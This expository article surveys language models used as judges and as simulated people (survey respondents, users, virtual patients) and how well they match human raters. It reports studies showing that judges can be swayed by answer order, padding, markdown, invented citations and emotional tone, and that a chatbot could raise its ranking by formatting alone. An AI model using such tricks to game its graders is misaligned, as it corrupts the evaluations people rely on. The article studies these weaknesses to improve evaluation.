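# Language models as judges and simulators of human behaviour, and the limits of their fidelity

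## How language models stand in for people

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing until it predicts well how a passage continues, then train it further to act as an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training the models first on a mix of public web pages, other datasets and text that other models generated, then toward the values the company wants in an assistant.

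Researchers and companies now use these models in place of people in two ways. An *LLM judge* rates, compares or grades text that a human rater would otherwise read. A *simulator* produces the words a person would otherwise supply, such as a survey answer or an account of chest pain. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) attribute the appeal to cost and scale, because a model answers almost at once and for far less than a participant's fee. It is harder to establish whether the model's answer can replace the participant's. One reason for doubt is that the second stage of training makes the model helpful and well informed, and many of the people it has to simulate are neither.

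### Three ways to judge

A language model acting as a judge works from a prompt, the text that sets its task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives templates for the common formats. In a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains a question and two answers, and the model picks the better answer. In pointwise scoring, the prompt contains a single answer, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a score from 1 to 10. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of models that instruct patients as they leave hospital, uses pointwise scoring to rate conversations from 1 to 5 on criteria such as naturalness. Each score has a one-line description. For naturalness, a 1 means the exchange is robotic or repetitive, and a 5 means it flows seamlessly.

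The remaining format is the rubric, a list of criteria written beforehand, which OpenAI uses in its medical benchmark, HealthBench. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), GPT-4.1 checks whether a reply meets each criterion, such as including a necessary fact or avoiding jargon, and the score is the total for the criteria met divided by the maximum possible total. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built the benchmark's 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria with 262 physicians.

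With a rubric, people decide what counts and the model only checks for it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction between assigning points against defined criteria and choosing between two answers. Choosing between answers can rank them more accurately. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, covers an experiment with answers of known quality levels. Attorneys who compared the answers in pairs recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while rubric scores barely recovered it. A GPT-5.4 grader also came closer to the attorneys' order when it compared pairs. But a comparison alone doesn't give failed candidates the reasons for their grade, which examiners should give them.

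### Three kinds of simulator

A *simulated respondent* is a language model prompted to answer a survey or take part in an experiment as a given kind of person would. The researcher puts the person's age, gender and education into the prompt, describes the question or experimental condition, and asks for a reply. If the prompt instead contains one real person's interview transcript or past answers, researchers call the result a digital twin.

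A *user simulator* is a model that plays the person who talks to an AI system under test. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that the same model often also acts as a judge, rating afterwards how well the system served that user.

A *virtual patient* is a language model that plays a patient so that medical students can practise or medical models can be tested. *Doctor-R1* (2025), a project to train a doctor model, prompts its virtual patient to show hesitation and changes of mood, and instructs it, "Do not reveal all key information at once."

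A simulated respondent usually gives one answer to a fixed question, whereas a user simulator or virtual patient has to hold a conversation. Each of its turns depends on what the other party just said and shapes what they say next, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the exchange.

### A consultation with no people in it

Medical schools were using stand-ins for patients decades before language models. A *role-played patient*, or standardised patient, is an actor coached to present a set case. These actors appear in the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), an exam made up of short stations. At each station, the student performs a task, such as taking a history or explaining a diagnosis, and an examiner marks the performance against listed criteria. *LLM-Powered Virtual Patient Agents for Interactive Clinical Skills Training with Automated Feedback* (Voigt and Sugamiya,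 2025) describes the exam as essential but expensive, because it needs professional actors and expert feedback.

In *AI-Simulated Clinical Consultations*, Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model far weaker than today's, to simulate and grade medical consultations. They took four paediatric stations from mock exams at the University of Leeds: a mother's worries about the MMR vaccine, a diagnosis of meningitis, a harmless heart murmur, and a teenager who had harmed herself. One copy of the model played the patient or parent, and a second played the doctor and opened the conversation. The two exchanged messages until one made a closing remark, and a third copy then graded the doctor from the transcript. Three paediatric consultants and three patient volunteers assessed the results.

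The model is out of date, but the design is still typical, and nearly every step of it relies on assumptions about human behaviour.

- **Manner.** The researchers instructed the patient model to use colloquial language and filler words. That is their idea of how a worried parent talks.
- **Disclosure.** Asked what had happened, the simulated teenager told the whole story in one reply. Assessors noted that real patients hesitate. In this version the doctor gets a full history without having to earn it.
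- **Persuasion.** The clinicians found that the simulated patient changed its mind more easily than real ones do. At the vaccine station, changing a mind is much of what the doctor is there for.
- **Ending.** The researchers set no time limit, and the conversation stopped only when a model closed it.
- **Grading.** The examiner model marked very leniently until the researchers added an instruction to be strict, so the doctor's grade depends partly on that sentence.

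The loop does not include whether the parent vaccinates the next day. Adding another judge does not necessarily help. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) uses a judge model to check which items on the patient sheet came up in everything the virtual patient said. This measures faithfulness to the sheet, so a patient who recited the sheet would get full marks.

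Developers now routinely test and train models on conversations with simulated users. Among product benchmarks, tau-bench pairs a customer-service agent with a simulated customer, and *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) tests medical models on 3,000 virtual patients across 21 hospital departments. In safety testing, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its experts write a specification of a synthetic user, an earlier Claude model writes that user's messages, and each conversation is graded against a rubric for its area of risk. A broader audit ran about 4,100 sessions per model, with an investigator model setting up scenarios and a judge model scoring the behaviour. Anthropic has also released Petri, a public toolbox that divides the work in the same way and that the UK's AI Security Institute has used. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the investigator can invent the user and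 run the whole conversation from one paragraph of instructions. For training, the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated user that refines requests and asks follow-up questions to generate practice data for an agent, and *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) adds a fourth model that imitates the agent's software tools.

### Five levels of fidelity

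*Fidelity* is how closely a model's output matches what the people it stands in for would say or do, on a specified measure. The measure has to be specified because a simulator can match people well on one measure and poorly on another.

| Level | What the researcher compares with people |
|---|---|
| Average answer | The mean rating or score of a group |
| Spread of answers | How far the group's answers vary, and how many people give each one |
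| Individual | Whether the model gives the answer this particular person gave |
| Course of a conversation | What the person reveals, asks, accepts or refuses, turn by turn |
| Conclusion about the tested system | The success rate, ranking or safety verdict that comes out of the test |

A model can match a group's average answer without matching the spread of its answers. If half the group rates a policy 1 and half rates it 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had rated it 3. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews 21 simulation studies. Most checked the average, fewer checked the variance, and those that did typically found the models less diverse than people. In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues report an extreme example. They gave models the traits of a sample of 473 adults. On a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort,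 Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 0.01 points of the human average when the prompt stated traits as numbers. The personas also took two tests made up of trick questions, such as how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. (Many people say 27 cubic feet, but a hole has no dirt in it.) Every Sonnet 4.6 persona got full marks on both tests, including those whose prompts described unreflective people, compared with under 10% of the human sample. Three other models did make mistakes, but 49 to 85% of their personas still had perfect scores.

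A simulator can reproduce the spread of a population's answers without predicting individuals' answers well, and the two goals can conflict. Suppose 70 of 100 people answer yes. A simulator that assigns 70 yeses and 30 noes at random reproduces the spread exactly and matches, on average, 58 of the individuals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). One that answers yes for everybody matches 70 individuals, but its answers have no spread. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on four tasks in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* and found that richer personal profiles raised accuracy about individuals but sometimes worsened the match to the population. Accuracy about individuals may also generalise poorly. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites an average correlation of only about 0.20 between digital twins and their human originals on new material.

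In simulated conversations, errors can cancel out and go unnoticed. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) distinguishes communicative fidelity (the style, length and politeness of the messages) from decision fidelity (whether the customer moves toward or away from a purchase as real customers do). Suppose there are equal numbers of buyers and non-buyers, and that buyers move toward a purchase in 80% of their turns and non-buyers in 20%. A simulator that does so in half of all turns, whichever group it is playing, matches the average but is wrong about both groups. A sales agent's skill lies in telling those groups apart, so a test with this simulator would not measure that skill.

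A simulator that sounds natural can still produce misleading results about the system being tested. Zhou and colleagues found that overly cooperative simulators raised agents' success rates above what the same agents achieved with people. For example, a virtual patient who volunteers everything hides the difference between a medical model that asks good follow-up questions and one that asks none, however lifelike the patient sounds. A crude simulator may still rank two systems correctly if its faults lower both scores equally, so ranking systems requires less fidelity than estimating their success rates. Anthropic treats its audit scores mainly as comparisons between models, since the absolute values depend on which scenarios are included. It also classed one result, on influence campaigns, as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

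### The human ceiling and agreement by chance

People often disagree with one another, and their own answers change over time. The *human ceiling* is the level of agreement they do reach, and it is the fair benchmark for a model that stands in for them. For individuals, researchers measure it by asking the same person twice. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations, built from interviews with 1,000 people, that predicted those people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. For conversations, Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people do the same tasks. On a 100-point index, the groups' similarity to one another was 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

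A percentage of the human ceiling can overstate how well a simulator predicts individuals, though. *Mind the Gaps* reports an accuracy score of 0.717 for one set of digital twins, or 87.7% of the ceiling. The earlier simulator that answers yes for everybody is right about 70 people in 100. If those 100 people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, it reaches 87.5% of the ceiling without using any information about them. A percentage of the ceiling should therefore be reported alongside the score of a baseline like this one.

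Judges have the same problem whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Say a judge and a clinician each read 100 replies from a medical chatbot:

| | Clinician: safe | Clinician: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: safe | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| Judge: unsafe | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The judge and the clinician agree on 88 of the 100 replies, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Both say "safe" 91% of the time, and two raters who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree on 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09, or about 83.6%, of the replies. *Cohen's kappa* is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table also shows that the judge caught only three of the nine replies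 the clinician thought unsafe. A judge that called every reply safe would have higher raw agreement, at 91%, but a kappa of zero.

Kappa also has a human ceiling, which is sometimes low. In the Leeds experiment, Saggar and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The examiner model's average agreement with the clinicians was 0.39, while the clinicians' average agreement with one another was 0.33. This can happen if each clinician is idiosyncratic and the model tracks what they have in common, although with three clinicians and four stations the gap could easily be luck. Either way, matching examiners who agree this little is weak evidence that the grades are right. *Beyond Prompt* (2026), on virtual patients with cognitive impairment, had five human raters score practice cases and discuss their differences before they began. Their agreement on how well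 the simulated impairments matched the intended ones reached 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. Agreement between people and the model judge was 0.67, and because the raters agreed so closely with one another, the shortfall is attributable to the model judge.

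## How often LLM judges agree with human raters

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by giving people and the model the same texts and counting how often their verdicts match. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did this for chatbot answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Researchers still cite that conclusion, although GPT-4 is long out of date and the agreement rate depends heavily on how one counts ties.

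### Chatbots in 2023

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six chatbots answered them, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained as an assistant. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better reply. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 of its votes.

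They defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For the first answers in MT-Bench, the results were:

| Votes counted | Two random guessers | Two people | GPT-4 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes, including ties | 33% | 63% | 66% |
| Only votes that picked a winner | 50% | 81% | 85% |

The well-known figure of "over 80%" comes from the second row. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the researchers counted the pair as a tie if its two verdicts differed. Leaving out ties therefore removes about a third of the votes, including many on pairs that either the judge or the people found hard to rank. It also makes weak judges look better than they are. In the Arena data, GPT-3.5 agreed with people on 54% of all votes, ten points behind GPT-4. Without ties it reached 83%, only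 four points behind, but that figure covers about half of the votes.

The study also tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, each judged in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. When GPT-4 solved each problem first and had its solution included in the judging prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. A judge can agree with human raters on matters of preference and still be misled by the answer it is judging. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark built to test judges, provides further evidence of this from a later model. A GPT-4o judge that first wrote its own reference answer scored between 51 and 75 out of 100 on the different parts of the test.

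### Physicians and the HealthBench grader

Medical benchmarks usually rely on rubrics instead of comparisons. OpenAI checked HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians on 29,511 cases, each made up of a conversation, a chatbot's reply and one criterion. Usually two of the 186 physicians judged each case, marking the criterion as met or not met.

The measure was *macro F1*. For "met" verdicts, F1 combines the proportion of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physician shares with the proportion of the physician's "met" verdicts that the grader reproduces. Macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the other. Like kappa, it is low for a grader that always returns the more common verdict. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, but a grader that marked everything as met would score only about 0.44. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement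 in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation. The grader therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, though that level of agreement isn't high.

Later benchmarks have changed the task or the grader. HealthBench Professional, one of the tests in *InclusionMed* (2026), has 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions, and it adjusts scores for reply length. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, pairs a GPT-5.1 grader with a smaller judge that physicians supervised.

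The most informative recent comparison comes from Japan. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine and tried nine grader configurations on 997 criterion judgments from 77 of them. Two physicians judged each case, and a group led by physicians settled their disagreements. All nine graders matched the settled labels better than the physicians matched each other, which sounds like a clear win for the machines. But the physicians can also be compared with the settled labels:

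| Rater | Compared with | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best grader (Qwen3.8-27B) | Settled labels | 0.851 |
| Weakest grader (GPT-6.1-Sol) | Settled labels | 0.795 |
| First physician | Settled labels | 0.858 |
| Second physician | Settled labels | 0.898 |
| First physician | Second physician | 0.756 |

Both physicians match the settled labels slightly more often than the best grader does, though they had an advantage because those labels started from theirs. The grader appears to win only when its accuracy is compared with how often the physicians agree with each other. If two physicians each match the settled label 87% of the time and make their errors independently, they agree with each other only about 77% of the time (0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13). A grader that is right 85% of the time can therefore exceed that figure while being slightly less accurate than either physician.

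On 52 consultations that overlap with HealthBench's physician data, English-language graders agreed with individual physicians less than the physicians agreed with one another (about 0.67 versus 0.728). The best grader was Qwen3.8-27B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. It is an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, and it graded better than the most capable models.

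*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids most of the unequal comparison. Three senior physicians judge 159 replies without seeing one another's verdicts. The researchers score the automated grader against the majority verdict, and each physician against the other two. Where those two differ, a fourth physician decides. The grader passes if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their mean. The second criterion is too generous, because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes passing easier.

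### Clinical notes and hazards

LLM judges of clinical summaries have a mixed record across several studies reviewed in *AI Consilium* (2026). Croxford and colleagues found high agreement between a judge and human raters on clinical summarisation, a fairly constrained task. Shi and colleagues found that ratings of real cases by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. Williams and colleagues compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria, and pooling the judges into a jury helped little.

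*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) covers 823 patient encounters and seven successive experiments with a system that writes clinical notes. Clinicians and a language model each wrote rubrics, and the researchers compared how these ranked the same notes. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In the first four experiments, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between clinicians and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician and the model. In the last three, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician and the model. The model's agreement with clinicians rose by only 0.02 to 0.08, and much of the reversal came from clinicians agreeing less with each other. The notes had improved, so their scores clustered near the top and the notes were harder to rank.

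The highest agreement figures come from BehvJudge, a judge that looks for hazards. It is part of *MATRIX*, a framework for testing the safety of chatbots that take medical histories. A simulated patient talks to the chatbot, and BehvJudge reads the transcript. Lim, He and colleagues (2025) generated 80 safe consultations across ten specialties, then used OpenAI's o1 to produce two dangerous versions of each, in which the chatbot mishandled the patient. This gave 240 transcripts in total. Ten UK clinicians labelled 24 transcripts each.

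With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, BehvJudge caught 99.9% of the hazardous transcripts, compared with 95% for the clinicians. Both correctly labelled 84% of the safe ones as safe. The F1 score for hazards was 0.96 for the judge and 0.94 for the clinicians, though flagging every transcript would have scored 0.80, because two thirds were hazardous.

Lim and colleagues counted as correct whatever they had instructed o1 to insert, so these numbers measure how well a rater recovers a planted hazard, whereas the HealthBench figures measure agreement with clinicians. Only one clinician read each transcript, so the study can't show how often clinicians agree with one another. The false alarms would also matter more in practice, where hazards are rarer. If 20 conversations in 1,000 were hazardous, a judge with these error rates would flag all 20 along with about 157 safe ones, and only one flag in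 nine would be correct. GPT-4.1 caught fewer hazards (92%) but passed 93% of the safe transcripts, which could make it the better choice where staff have to review every flag.

### Why agreement varies with the task

Agreement rates vary partly because some cases are closer than others. In MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for evenly matched chatbots to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Borgohain and Mariathas found a similar pattern among physicians, who split on 38.5% of cases in the lowest band of quality and on only 1.9% of cases where nearly all had marked the criterion as met. This difference is partly automatic, since a near-unanimous verdict leaves little room for disagreement. An agreement rate measured on very unequal systems will therefore be too high for a comparison of two good ones, which is the comparison a developer usually faces when choosing between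 two versions of the same model.

Explicit criteria help too, mainly when they refer to something visible in the text or image. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested six models on ten sets of human annotations. On photographs of skin lesions, the models judged colour well, such as whether there was a bluish glow, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On replies offering emotional support to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten aspects, which tended to be those that call for more emotional intelligence or grasp of context. *AI Consilium* gives a reason to validate a judge on each criterion separately, since good agreement on factual completeness doesn't carry over to safety or the choice of treatment.

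But clearer criteria can raise agreement only so far. Borgohain and Mariathas classified HealthBench's criteria by whether they called for a value judgment (using words like "appropriate") or stated a fact or procedure. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with value-laden wording, but this wording, the length of the criterion and the length of the reply together explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement.

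It is unclear whether LLM judges match lay raters more easily than experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the Arena's public voters 87% of the time, about as often as with the graduate students on MT-Bench. Calderon and colleagues found that most models could replace crowd-workers who labelled the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but that without examples in the prompt, no model could replace experts who rated summaries. The tasks also differed, so expertise may not explain that result. Medical experts may know things that are in neither the rubric nor the transcript, which is a reason to expect less agreement with them on open questions.

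### One correct label, several competent opinions

Nearly all of these studies reduce several human opinions to one correct answer. In HealthBench's data, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and 94% of cases had exactly two raters, so a disagreement was nearly always one against one, and no grader could match both. If every case had two raters, no grader could match more than about 89% of the individual labels (all of them in the 77.5% of cases where the physicians agreed, and half in the rest). An "error" on a disputed case may just mean that the grader gave the same answer as the other physician.

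Differences in how harshly individual physicians mark explain little of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variation in labels to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion and the remaining 81.8% to the case. They also found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but on only 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Physicians can agree that a question has no settled answer, but have more trouble agreeing when they must guess what the patient meant. Better-specified test conversations could therefore increase agreement between physicians, though probably not by much, as these categories of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation.

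Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual raters being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. HealthBench has no comparable figure because no physician graded the same case twice.

Calderon and colleagues devised the alternative annotator test, which measures whether a model matches a group of human raters about as well as a member of that group does. The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares both that person's ratings and the model's with those of the remaining raters, so it does not need a correct answer.

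Suppose Ana and Ben rate a reply as good, Carl rates it as bad, and the model rates it as good. With Carl left out, the model matches both of the others and Carl matches neither, so the model wins. With Ana left out, the model and Ana each match Ben and not Carl, so they tie, and the test counts a tie in favour of both. After doing this for every item, the researcher has two proportions for each person:

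- *p*, the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person
- *q*, the share on which the person did at least as well as the model

The model beats that person if *p* is significantly greater than *q* − ε, where ε allows for the higher cost of human raters. A correction for multiple tests limits the number of wins due to luck. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues recommend using at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

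The allowance, ε, is set at 0.1 for crowd-workers and 0.2 for experts, so with enough items a model can trail an expert by almost 20 percentage points and still pass. Passing means that the model is an acceptable substitute given its lower cost, not that it is as good as the expert. A hospital that wants a safety check may reasonably set ε at zero.

Even with this allowance, none of the six models passed on MT-Bench, the data behind the original claim of human-level agreement. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items, while pairs of experts agreed on 66%, yet it beat none of the three experts. The sample had only 120 items and about two raters for each, so too little data, as well as weak judging, may explain the failure. For the replies to queer teenagers, four experts rated 880 items, and pairs of them agreed 69% of the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each beat three of these experts and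 passed overall, while Gemini 1.5 Pro beat none. On the ratings of summaries, no model passed at first, but two did once the prompt included four examples of human ratings. Asking the models to reason step by step made many of them worse.

The test still favours the majority view. Calderon and colleagues prove that when people choose between categories, the ideal judge always predicts the majority vote. If one physician in three regularly spots a danger that the other two miss, a judge that never spots it will do very well on the test. The paper offers variants for such cases, including one that gives weight to minority opinions and one that compares the model with a single trusted expert.

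### Errors that agreement leaves out of sight

An agreement rate counts a judge's errors without showing which system they favour. Suppose people prefer each of two chatbots in 500 of 1,000 comparisons, and a judge agrees with them 90% of the time. If its 100 errors fall evenly, the result is still 500 to 500, but if they all favour the first chatbot, it wins by 600 to 400. Zheng and colleagues saw hints of such bias. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, although the data were too limited to establish self-preference. Reporting the number and direction of a judge's errors for each system would show whether it favours one. All nine graders in *JHealthBench-L*, for example, were stricter than the physicians, which does little harm to a ranking if they are equally strict with every system.

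Agreement with human raters also doesn't show whether the criteria themselves are suitable. Hisada and colleagues graded identical replies with two versions of the rubrics, one translated into Japanese and one adapted by physicians. One consultation, about chest pain, had come from Brazil, so the translated rubric rewarded giving the Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 replies in Japanese did so, but 48 met the adapted criterion, which rewarded giving Japan's number, 119. The score of one reply by Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84, although the grader had applied both versions correctly. Across all reworded criteria, 17.7% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked unchanged criteria again. The ranking of 18 models still stayed much the same, with a tau of 0.82.

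The physicians also found faults in the original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for sound advice on what to do while waiting for an ambulance. A grader and a physician could agree that a reply met this criterion, and the reply would still lose points for good advice.

Finally, a judge validated on one kind of text may fail on another, and the text in a validation study often differs from the text the judge later grades. The physician labels for HealthBench cover 34 general criteria, a tiny fraction of the benchmark's total. Hisada and colleagues chose their grader using replies from three strong commercial models, then used it to grade models as small as 8 billion parameters, which may make different mistakes. In *MATRIX*, Llama 3.3's F1 as a judge was above 0.93 for hernia and urinary infections but below 0.85 for gynaecology. Lim and colleagues later ran BehvJudge, with Gemini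 2.5 Pro, on 2,100 new simulated conversations. The hazards in those conversations were the chatbots' own mistakes, which may be less obvious than the ones o1 had been asked to write.

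## What makes an LLM judge change its verdict

An agreement rate shows how often a judge errs, but not why. Researchers look for the reasons with *perturbation tests*, in which they change one feature of the prompt that should make no difference, such as which answer comes first, and count how many verdicts change. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same prompt differently when asked again. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore sent every unaltered prompt twice and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. Claude Haiku 5.5 reversed about 15 verdicts in 100 when they swapped the two answers and about 9 in 100 when they changed nothing, so about 6 of the reversals can be attributed to the swap.

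The test covered five judges from 2026 and two older ones, using pairs of answers in which the better one was known. Every judge was told to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed, beyond those that changed when the judge was simply asked again.

| What the researchers did | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
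|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped the answers | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Claimed that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Put a famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1–6 |
| Padded the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Padded the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Added an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Added an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
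| Rewrote either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |

The newer judges are far more consistent when the order of the answers is swapped. However, adding padding or a citation to the better answer affects their verdicts more than it affected GPT-4o's.

### The order of the answers

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose two judges each compare chatbots A and B on 100 questions, reading every pair of answers in both orders, and each reverses 20 verdicts after the swap.

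| | One-sided judge | Merely unsteady judge |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A in both orders | 40 | 40 |
| Picks B in both orders | 40 | 40 |
| Picks whichever comes first | 20 | 10 |
| Picks whichever comes second | 0 | 10 |
| **A's wins if A always comes first** | **60** | **50** |
| **A's wins if A always comes second** | **40** | **50** |

A tester who uses the one-sided judge and always puts chatbot A first will report that A wins 60 to 40, even though the two chatbots are equally good. The unsteady judge's reversals cancel out.

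*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how strongly 21 judges favoured one answer position on MT-Bench, as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to the first answer. The one-sided judge above would score 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, enough to turn an even contest into a 69 to 31 split. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) also almost always repeated their own verdicts, so a developer who checked only their consistency would have rated them highly.

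A judge's lean towards the first or second answer also varies with the task. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of summaries on which the same model's verdict depended on the order. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also mostly favoured the second summary, yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Twenty-nine questions is a small sample, but the reversal is reason enough to test a judge on the task at hand instead of relying on a published figure. The problem also extends to rubric scoring, where *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies it by rotating the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores.

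The order of the answers seems to affect verdicts mainly when the judge is unsure. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each answer without writing any text. Across most of the tests, 30% of verdicts flipped when the model had given its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when the probability was above 0.9. It is still unclear why an unsure judge favours one position. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no such preference in five judges shown pairs of identical answers, and suggests that better training in following instructions has reduced it.

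### Length and formatting

Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge that prefers them may be right. Soumik separated length from content with two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, the longer answer expanded the shorter one to nearly three times its length without adding facts. In another 25, the shorter answer was the longer one cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was better.

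For the expanded pairs, length bias is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones (−0.12). All five recognised the complete answer in at least 88% of the truncated pairs, so the three that favoured longer answers could also usually detect missing material.

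Norman and colleagues seem to contradict this. Across ordinary MT-Bench answers, they found a correlation of at most about 0.01 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But ordinary answers also differ in many other ways, which can hide a length preference that appears when the content is the same. The controlled pairs are better evidence, even though there are only 50 of them.

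The 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment were less likely to choose an answer once it was padded, and their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more likely to choose a padded answer, whether it was the better or the worse of the two. The newer judges may be partly right, because both answers in these pairs were correct and the better one was only clearer, an advantage that padding can remove. Differences in training are a likely reason the models differ. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) offers that explanation for Skywork, the only one of its four judges without a length bias.

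Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. He showed them the same content as plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five strongly preferred markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, compared with 73 to 97% for those four judges, so readability may not fully explain the judges' preference. Two people are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the small sample is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. A chatbot could therefore improve its ranking with such judges by adding bullet points.

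### Tone, citations and the majority

The largest effects in Lukassen and colleagues' table come from emotional tone. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to maths and science questions to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful while keeping their conclusions. When the better answer was emotional, the 2026 judges' median accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Emotion in the worse answer had almost no effect because the judges had already rejected that answer without it.

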